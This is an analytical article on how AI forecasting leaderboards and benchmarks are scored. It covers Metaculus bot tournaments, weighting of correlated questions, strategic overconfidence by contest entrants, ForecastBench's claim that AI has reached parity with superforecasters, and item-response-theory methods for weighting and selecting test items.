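The winner's lead over second place was 149 points. In a review of its tournaments up to May 2026, Metaculus cites the maker of nostreambot, who reported that the bot lost 80 points on one question by mixing up units and about 150 points by missing ten questions. These mistakes may come from a different season than the 149-point lead, but they show that a bot can lose more than half of such a lead to one software bug and all of it to a short outage.

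The gap is small by the usual statistical standard. The intervals above imply a standard error of about 540 points for GreeneiBot2's total and about 700 for Preseen-Atlas's. Even if their scores had a correlation of 0.9 across questions, the standard error of the gap would be over 300 points.

Bots sometimes lose even more points on a single question. In September 2024, partway through the first season, Metaculus's bot mf-bot-3 was 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in head-to-head comparisons with the Pros. One reason for the difference was a question about a music award. The typical bot gave "Rockstar" a 62% chance of winning, while mf-bot-3 gave it 1%. "Rockstar" won, and according to Metaculus, mf-bot-3 lost 383 points on that forecast. The Pros had not received the question, so it did not affect the head-to-head comparison.

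### Giving related questions less weight

Metaculus once asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. If the virus spread widely, many of those questions would resolve "yes" together, so they give less evidence of skill than 15 unrelated questions would.

For the bot leaderboard, Metaculus therefore proposed weights. An independent question counts as 1, and each question in a group of *N* logically related ones counts as

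log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

| Related questions | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 |

A repeated question counts as 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people could choose other weights. The formula discounts small groups more heavily than large ones. If we read a group's weight as its number of independent questions, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.9 between two related questions, 0.5 among three and 0.16 among 64.

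On the leaderboard of September 22, 2024, the question weights moved Metaculus's bot mf-bot-1 from 13th to sixth. It had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as one and a half questions after weighting. Another bot, RyansAGI, fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered over 100 questions. In spring 2026, the top ten bots on the bot-only questions would have been the same without the weights, with only eighth and tenth place swapped.

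The timing of outcomes can also distort a leaderboard during a season. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" early but usually cannot resolve "no" until the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of 100 events that each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, about two will have happened and none will have resolved "no", so a forecaster who says 50% on everything will lead one who correctly says 20%. Metaculus therefore leaves each question out of the ranking until its scheduled date.

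### Why betting on one event can win

Weights help only if the organizers notice that the questions are related, and one event can affect questions that look quite different. In the first section's election example, betting on one candidate worsened the expected score but raised the chance of first place.

Paleka and colleagues show the same effect with a toy model in which the shared event only shifts the odds. A hidden fair coin sets every visible coin's chance of heads to either 2/3 or 1/3. One forecaster always gives heads a 2/3 chance, another always says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. The table shows their expected log scores per toss.

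| Forecast for heads | If the coins favor heads | If the coins favor tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually finishes second, whichever way the hidden coin lands. The honest forecaster finishes first only if the tosses split almost evenly. With ten tosses, that means exactly five heads, which has a probability of 14%. With 100 tosses, it means between 42 and 58 heads, which has a probability of about 4%. Adding questions that depend on the same event therefore makes the honest forecaster less likely to finish first.

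Adding independent questions has the opposite effect. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five independent numeric questions, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 less accurate rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% with one distorted answer and 17.3% with two. Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best results, so the last two figures are probably a little inflated. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped much less.

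Gambling can still help forecasters in longer contests. In another of their simulations, with 100 participants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time. Skilled but imperfect forecasters who made some answers overconfident did so about 15% of the time. When only the top few places win a prize, more variable scores can help because finishing last is no worse than finishing sixth.

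#### A winner who did it on purpose

Human forecasters have used this strategy deliberately. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one, since "last place was no worse than second". He thought other entrants were underestimating the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices, so he gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given on each alone.

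Russia did invade. Kupyn believed that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if it had not, and he also credited luck. Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, had told the organizers when he entered that he was being deliberately overconfident to improve his chance of a very high score.

In the same contest, a few disputed answers changed the ranking. After a participant pointed out errors, the organizers reconsidered the outcomes of three questions. Third, fourth and fifth place changed, but first and second did not.

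### Remedies, and whether language models gamble

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a forecaster that gambles is unlikely to guess right every time. The forecasts must also be made on different dates. If a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, its answers about 2025 and 2026 both depend on the same presidential election.

Splitting a tournament into separate periods protects better against one gambler than against many. Suppose each of four periods depends on one even-odds election. A gambler who treats one candidate as certain each time must guess all four winners to get a better Brier score than a forecaster who honestly reports 50%, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. But if 16 gamblers each pick a different combination of winners, one of them is sure to succeed. A contest with 173 bots might therefore need many periods.

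Paleka and colleagues also point to finance, where analysts report the variability of a fund's returns alongside the average. Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it rises too steeply, they again have reason to gamble. A lottery also doesn't help if a company's goal is to advertise first place.

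It is unclear whether language models gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues doubt it, because a successful bet requires consistent answers across many related questions, and the models they discuss were not very consistent. In a survey of bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament, the prize winners who took the more cautious approach of capping their bots' most extreme probabilities tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), although this does not prove that the caps were the reason.

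A bot can also benefit from an unintentional gamble. If one model consistently overestimates the chance of war and another underestimates it, their errors work like opposite bets, and which one scores better will depend on what happens.

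## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a leaderboard from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares human and AI forecasts from different years, whereas bots and professionals in the Metaculus tournaments answered the same questions in the same season. Its human entry is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks since then. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

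### What goes into the score

Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from data such as stock prices, economic statistics, weather records and counts of armed conflicts. The institute scores the two kinds separately and weights them equally, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

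By August 2026, the superforecasters' score included 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset results. The weight of each one is

market question: 1/2 × 1/57 = 0.88% of the total

dataset result: 1/2 × 1/521 = 0.096% of the total

A market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a dataset result. But the whole human question set had 200 questions, according to slides by the ForecastBench team (2025), so the 521 dataset results cannot all come from separate questions. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and five of those dates had passed, so the 521 are probably about five results for each of roughly 100 questions. A market question would then count only about twice as much as a dataset question.

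Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and 63.9 on dataset questions, which correspond to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.130. The Brier scores average 0.085, which gives an overall index of 70.9. Changing one market question from a perfect forecast to a complete miss would have lowered the overall index by about 1.5 points, half of the superforecasters' lead over the best AI entry at the time. The same change to one dataset result would have lowered it by about 0.16 points.

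Because the index uses a square root, it can reward forecasters for exaggerating their probabilities. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest probabilities, but they corrected this in an addendum after a reader questioned it. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect an index of 52 by reporting that probability and 60 by reporting 100%. The incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows, so it matters little with hundreds of results.

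Many of the dataset questions have correlated outcomes or can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, examined 200 dataset questions from two rounds in late 2025. Forty asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The temperatures at these stations had an average correlation of 0.93. Part of that correlation is seasonal, but one warm or cold spell could still settle many questions together. Another 40 asked whether a stock would rise, and every system did about as well as a coin toss. Twenty asked whether some kind of conflict would jump to more than ten times its recent average, which never happened.

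### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score depends far more on the difficulty of the questions than on the forecaster's skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in its main set of scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, and finds a similar pattern on ForecastBench. In Murphy's data, questions explain 62.2% of the variance and forecasting methods 2.7%. Unless the leaderboard corrects for difficulty, a forecaster who gets an easy round can therefore beat a better one who gets a hard round.

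ForecastBench's correction is

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

On a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. In this invented example, both events happen:

| | Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X, easy question | 95% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
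| Forecaster Y, hard question | 40% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.3600 | −0.1100 |

X has a much better Brier score than Y but did worse than the market, while Y beat the market. After the adjustment, Y is ahead.

Most dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute fits a *two-way fixed-effects model*, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general level, a question's difficulty and noise. Suppose an old model answered questions in both 2024 and 2026:

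| | Brier score, 2024 questions | Brier score, 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Old model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| New model | | 0.17 |

The old model scored 0.06 worse in 2026, so the fit estimates that the 2026 questions were 0.06 harder. By that estimate, the new model would have scored about 0.11 on the 2024 questions, just behind the superforecasters. But if a third of the old model's decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 questions were only 0.04 harder, and the new model is 0.03 behind the superforecasters. The institute reduces this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimate more than a year after their training data ends.

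In the real data, the chain of comparisons between 2024 and 2026 has many links. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other models. Scores on market questions can be compared without this chain, but only by assuming that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both periods.

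The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym on a forecasting forum, gives the results from the institute's methodology report. The adjusted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for a peer score, 0.78 for a Brier score measured against a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. A correlation of 0.91 is good for a whole leaderboard, but it is weak evidence that two forecasters nearly tied at the top are in the right order.

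New models appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days. According to Dominus, the report's stability analysis found that the correlation for market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. Only 25% would stay there by chance. A model's first published rank is therefore informative, but it can still change.

### The July 2026 claim

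When the benchmark started, superforecasters were more accurate than the best language model (p < 0.001), as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported in *ForecastBench*. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, the projection had moved to May 2027.

Some developers said they had already reached parity. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system as indistinguishable from superforecasters on the July 2024 questions. The system answered the same questions as the superforecasters, which avoids the problem of comparing across rounds. But it answered them after many of the outcomes were known, so its developers had to keep later information out of its searches.

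On July 2, 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which described startups whose systems were reportedly making large profits on prediction markets. The institute replied two weeks later with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested whether the leading AI entries were less accurate than the superforecasters overall:

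| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these is below 0.05, so the institute called the entries statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to pass the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events that call for judgment. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which lists systems after about ten days.

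A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that two forecasters are equal, because a small or noisy sample can easily produce one even when the forecasters differ. The intervals on the April leaderboard imply a standard error of about one index point for the difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's system of that time. With that precision, the test would miss a true gap of 1.2 points about 70% of the time. The best models took about six months to improve by that much, according to the institute's figures. The p-values near 0.15 correspond to gaps of about one standard error, which is slight evidence in favor of the superforecasters.

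The institute disclosed most of this in its post, including that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical bridge to them becomes less reliable with time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. The word "likely" in the post's title is therefore reasonable for Cassi's system, but the evidence is weaker for the other three entries.

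### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, responded in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who had made their forecasts once, two years earlier. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but this objection is hard to dismiss.

Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. But the benchmark uses the median forecast of 39 people rather than individual scores, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member, as a commenter noted on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the institute's 2025 post. Discussion might have improved the median further, but these forecasts can't show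 by how much.

Its criticism of the questions is partly right. It cites two supposed market questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can base much of its forecast on sports data for the first and climate data for the second. That weakens the argument that a lead on market questions shows judgment about new situations, although many other market questions concern politics and conflict.

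A third objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July post didn't address this for the newer systems.

It also points to a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. It says superforecasters were more confident than the market before the September 2025 rate cut, at 100% against the low 90s. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because raising a forecast from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. If the Fed had left rates unchanged, the 100% forecast would have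 received the worst possible score.

### Did anyone beat the market price?

Dominus asked whether any forecaster, human or AI, had added anything to the market price they could see. The market's Brier score is the measure of difficulty, so a forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's, before the institute adds back the average difficulty.

On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' mean Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of 0.0173 per question. The total is

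57 × 0.0173 = 0.99

The superforecasters' entire lead over the market is therefore about equal to the cost of one complete miss (a Brier score of 1).

Still, only an unusual question could erase the lead by itself. If the superforecasters' forecast was *p* and the market's was *m*, reversing the outcome would change their lead by 2 × |*p* − *m*|. One reversal could remove 0.99 only if they had disagreed with the market by about 50 percentage points. With disagreements of 20 points, it would take three reversals, all on questions where the superforecasters had been closer to the actual outcome than the market.

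The AI system's lead over the superforecasters is smaller still. Cassi's entry beat the market by 0.0220 per question, 0.0047 more than the superforecasters did. Over 57 questions, that comes to 0.27 Brier points. A superforecaster median of 52% on one event that did not happen would add about as much to their total score. By Dominus's intervals, the difference is only about 0.4 standard errors, so the ranking that made news in July could easily have been reversed by chance.

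The two scores also cover different lengths of time. Cassi's entry has the date May 10, 2026 in its name. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters 50 days later, on June 29. If Cassi began forecasting on the date in its name, it took the lead on the first day it was eligible, and all its questions in the August data had resolved within about three months. Some of the superforecasters' questions took up to two years to resolve.

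#### The test of 527 entries

Dominus then resampled the market questions 2,000 times for each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 of them. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true edge could be zero, and about two of those should come out significantly ahead by luck alone.

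The finding that nobody beat the market depends partly on how the results were corrected for multiple comparisons. Dominus seems to have corrected separately for forecasters who scored better than the market and those who scored worse. A single correction across both groups would probably have made the results for Cassi and the superforecasters significant too, because this type of correction is more lenient when most results are significant. Correcting separately is more cautious when testing a claim that somebody beat the market.

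Dominus gives some weight to the uncorrected results for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi because it came first on largely the same questions, so the winner's curse applies.

A forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August, and 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher. The institute's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price therefore raised the median by more than 16 points, while Cassi and the superforecasters differ by one point. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their written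 reasoning.

None of this proves that a particular system copies the market. A good independent forecaster will often agree with a good market, and developers don't publish what their systems look up.

Murphy found a similar result when he compared three leading AI systems with a baseline that needs no language model. The baseline submits the market price on market questions and the historical base rate on dataset questions. On shared questions from late 2025, none of the three systems significantly beat it overall. Murphy's own system did, by 3.4 index points, but its 2.3-point gain on market questions alone was not significant. He ran his system after the questions had resolved, with filters to keep out later information, so it has not yet shown the same advantage on live questions.

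#### Does the adjustment favor the humans?

The superforecasters and the AI systems have no market questions in common, so their scores are comparable only if beating the market is equally hard on both sets. Dominus found that the average entry does best against the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' edge. A forecaster with a larger share of questions priced near 50% could therefore score better without being more skilled.

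In this case the effect was negligible. The spread among the stronger forecasters was only 0.013, and reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool changed their edge from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This check accounts for differences in how certain the market was, but not for changes in the markets themselves, which may have become harder or easier to beat since 2024.

### A lower score for the same forecasts

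The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts were two years old and almost all of their resolved questions were the same. The score fell because the last term of the adjustment, the average difficulty, rose by 37% as new and harder questions resolved. This term is the market's mean Brier score over every resolved market question on the benchmark. The institute adds it to everyone's Brier score, so its rise lowered everyone's index.

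| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' edge over the market | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Superforecasters' market index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's edge over the market | −0.002 | 0.022 |
| Cassi's market index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The April edge for Cassi follows from the published index. That month's entry was an earlier version of the system.

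Adding a constant does not change the order on a given day, so the drift did not put Cassi ahead. It did make Cassi's improvement look smaller than it was. Cassi's index rose by less than a point, but its forecasts went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better. Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead readers about who is ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported April scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for Cassi, but a reader who compared that 80.3 with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would conclude that the AI was still nearly four points behind. Dominus recommends that the institute publish each forecaster's edge over the market, which does not drift, and mark on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would earn by copying the market.

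Dominus's main figures match the institute's where both are available. The p-values are the same, and the index formula reproduces the published 75.6. A leaderboard screenshot from April 20 in Murphy's paper shows the same 80.3, based on 56 resolved market questions (another resolved in July). There is a small discrepancy in the number of market questions in the human set, which Dominus counts as 90 and the ForecastBench team's slides list as 100.

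### Waiting for new human forecasts

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. The closest current comparison is Metaculus's summer tournament, in which professional forecasters led the bot team by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Robert de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he thought they could not compete. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

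If the superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the new round will remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, but it may still be too small to show which forecasts better. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters implies that their advantage over the market had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across questions. If the paired differences between superforecasters and an AI system vary as much, a round with 100 resolved market questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.018, which is roughly the superforecasters' advantage over the market. Detecting a gap of 0.0047, the current difference between the superforecasters and Cassi, would take about 1,500 questions.

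## Weighting and selecting items

Collecting 1,500 market questions to separate two close forecasters is slow and expensive, so researchers also try to learn more from the items they already have. Some researchers give more weight to items that separate strong systems from weak ones. Others discard uninformative items or choose a different set for each system. These methods can make a ranking more accurate, but they often make it depend on fewer items.

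### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* to score exams whose questions differ in quality. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system solves an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's *difficulty* and *a* is its *discrimination*. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. A system whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5 and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. If *a* is 1 for every item, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with items in place of opponents.

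An analyst estimates all these numbers together from a table of many systems' answers. An item looks difficult if few systems solve it, and discriminating if the systems that solve it also do well on the rest of the test. A computer searches for the values that make the answers in the table most probable. The analyst can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new system's ability from that system's answers alone.

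When two systems have answered the same items, their order depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items each one solved. The system with the higher sum has the higher ability. Solving a difficult item earns no extra credit unless that item also has a high discrimination.

In the earlier 100-question example, A alone solved six questions and B alone solved four, so A led 70 to 68. Suppose each of A's six questions has a discrimination of 0.5, estimated from other models' answers, and each of B's four has a discrimination of 1. If questions are weighted by discrimination, A's six add 3 points to its total and B's four add 4. The questions that both solved add the same amount to each total, so B now ranks first.

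But discrimination is hard to estimate. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted a related model to 1,194 people's forecasts on 32 questions. When they checked whether the item values stayed stable over time, they set every discrimination to 1, because reliable estimates would have needed a larger sample. AI evaluators usually have far fewer systems than this study had people. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to only 11 systems, then refits it to random resamples of them to see how much the estimates change.

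The standard fit also assumes that items are independent once ability is accounted for. Five questions about one passage break this assumption because their answers agree more than ability alone would explain, which can make all five look more discriminating than they are. The fit may then give these questions extra weight, whereas Metaculus gives related questions less weight.

Researchers in language processing were using item response theory by 2016. In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied it to leaderboards in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*.

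### Less noise, more concentration

A hypothetical test of 100 questions illustrates the benefits and risks of weighting. Ten questions have a discrimination of 2, and the other 90 have a discrimination of 0.5. Two systems differ in ability by 0.5, and every question's difficulty is midway between their abilities. The table gives the approximate chance that the stronger system ranks first, counting a tie as half a win, and the effective number of items defined earlier, with each difference multiplied by its weight.

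| Scoring | Stronger system first | Effective items | Stronger system first if the ten are no sharper than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87% | 50 | 81% |
| Weighted by discrimination | 92% | 12 | 77% |
| Weighted, but no weight above 1 | 91% | 34 | 80% |
| Only the ten sharp questions | 87% | 5 | 61% |

Weighting by discrimination improves the ranking as much as adding about 90 more of the less sharp questions would. But the comparison then depends on about 12 effective items instead of 50, and the ten sharp questions account for 64% of the stronger system's expected lead, up from 30%. If one system has memorized the answer to a sharp question it would otherwise have missed, the lead changes by about a quarter of its expected size, compared with an eighth under equal weights.

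The last column shows the results when the weights are wrong for the systems being compared. For example, the ten questions may have separated last year's models well but not this year's. Weighting then gives a worse ranking than a plain average, and using only the ten questions gives a much worse one.

Capping the weights avoids most of this risk. If no weight is above 1, the stronger system ranks first almost as often as with full weighting, and errors in the weights do little harm. The best cap depends on how uncertain the discriminations are, so leaderboard makers should choose it before seeing the ranking.

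### Choosing different questions for each model

Adaptive testing uses the same model to decide which question to ask next. The usual measure of how much an item reveals about a system's ability is its *information*:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

An item provides the most information about a system that has an even chance of succeeding on it. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5.

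*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* estimates a model's ability, gives it the most informative unused item, updates the estimate and repeats. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item. The paper estimated the item values from 102 language models, then tested the method on six others at many points during their training, using six benchmarks.

The table gives two of their measures. *Rank distance* is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same ability. *Variation* is how much the score changes from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both.

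| Measure | Questions | Random questions, percent correct | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

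Replacing the percentage with an ability estimate accounted for most of the improvement in rank distance. But this change barely reduced the variation with 100 random questions, and slightly increased it with 500. Most of the extra stability came from choosing questions at the right level for each model.

Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

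These results come from models in training, where developers need frequent tests that use little compute, so they do not show that the method can separate two nearly tied finished models. Adaptive scores are also harder to check, because two models may have answered few of the same questions. Comparing them then depends on the estimated item values, much as ForecastBench's comparison across years depends on its estimates of question difficulty.

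*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests. A prompt on which a model fails once in a thousand attempts provides only 0.4% as much information as an equally discriminating prompt on which it fails half the time. The rule therefore tends to skip prompts that rarely cause failures, though those failures may be the ones an evaluator most needs to find.

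#### Small fixed sets and stronger models

An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), reduced each benchmark to about 100 questions, the same for every model. In the tests of adaptive selection, it predicted ranks on other benchmarks much better than 100 random questions scored by percent correct, with a rank distance of 9.8 compared with 16.9. But its scores moved more from one point in training to the next, with a variation of 30.5 compared with 19.8 for the random questions.

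Small sets also become outdated as new models solve most of their questions. An adaptive test can switch to harder questions from the full benchmark, but it fails when a new model is much stronger than the models used to estimate the item values. Questions that none of those models solved get about the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot rank them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* therefore recommends re-estimating the values regularly with new models.

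Some evaluators instead discard questions that leading models answer correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates ability only from questions that at least one of the three strongest reference models missed. Such a rule can favor a model whose answers were not used to select the questions.

Suppose four equally good models each miss 10% of 1,000 questions at random, and three of them serve as the reference. The rule keeps about 271 questions, including all the reference models' mistakes but only about 27 of the fourth model's 100. Each reference model gets 63% of the remaining questions right, while the fourth gets 90%. The gap would be smaller in practice because models tend to miss the same questions. The stricter rule that Artificial Analysis used for CritPt, dropping only questions that seven models always solved, should cause less bias.

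### Choosing whole subtests

Selection can also work on groups of questions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, ranked the parts of a benchmark by their *signal-to-noise ratio*:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few training checkpoints / their mean score

They wanted benchmarks that would help developers choose training data. A developer might train two small models on different data, then train a large model on the data that produced the better small one. *Decision accuracy* is how often the small models rank in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

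The 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios had a higher combined ratio than the full test, and using only those subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, a set of AI-written questions, using only six subtests raised it by 5 points. Adding questions therefore does not always improve a test, because the extra ones may add more noise than signal.

However, the smaller test no longer measures the same thing, because it covers only 16 subjects and omits 41 that a user may care about. The ratio also depends on which models supply the scores. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models, so one very weak model can make a subtest look informative even if the subtest cannot separate the top two.

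Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may reveal poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is only weak support, since we would expect about seven by chance, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

Another of their remedies keeps every question but replaces right-or-wrong scoring with *bits per byte*, a finer measure that is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (programming tasks), and it improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. It doesn't concentrate the test on fewer items, but it requires access to a model's probabilities. It also measures the probability a model assigns to a particular answer, not whether the model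 can solve the problem unaided.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the underlying statistical model, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, only a fifth of the possible combinations. The statistical model accounts for the missing scores by estimating each benchmark's difficulty, so an AI model tested only on hard benchmarks is not at a disadvantage.

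The current version predicts a score with the two-parameter formula, using a benchmark's *slope* in place of an item's discrimination. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. So a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

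A benchmark's influence on a model's index value is roughly proportional to slope² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's expected score. The table assumes the two benchmarks are equally noisy.

| Model's index value | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML | Influence of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 155 | 88% | 68% | 3.3 |
| 165 | 98% | 83% | 0.8 |

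For a model at 145 on the index, one ARC-AGI score counts as much as about seven WeirdML scores, but a WeirdML score counts slightly more than an ARC-AGI score for a model at 165, near the recent leaders. The benchmarks' weights therefore vary with a model's position on the index, and the order at the top depends mostly on the benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered.

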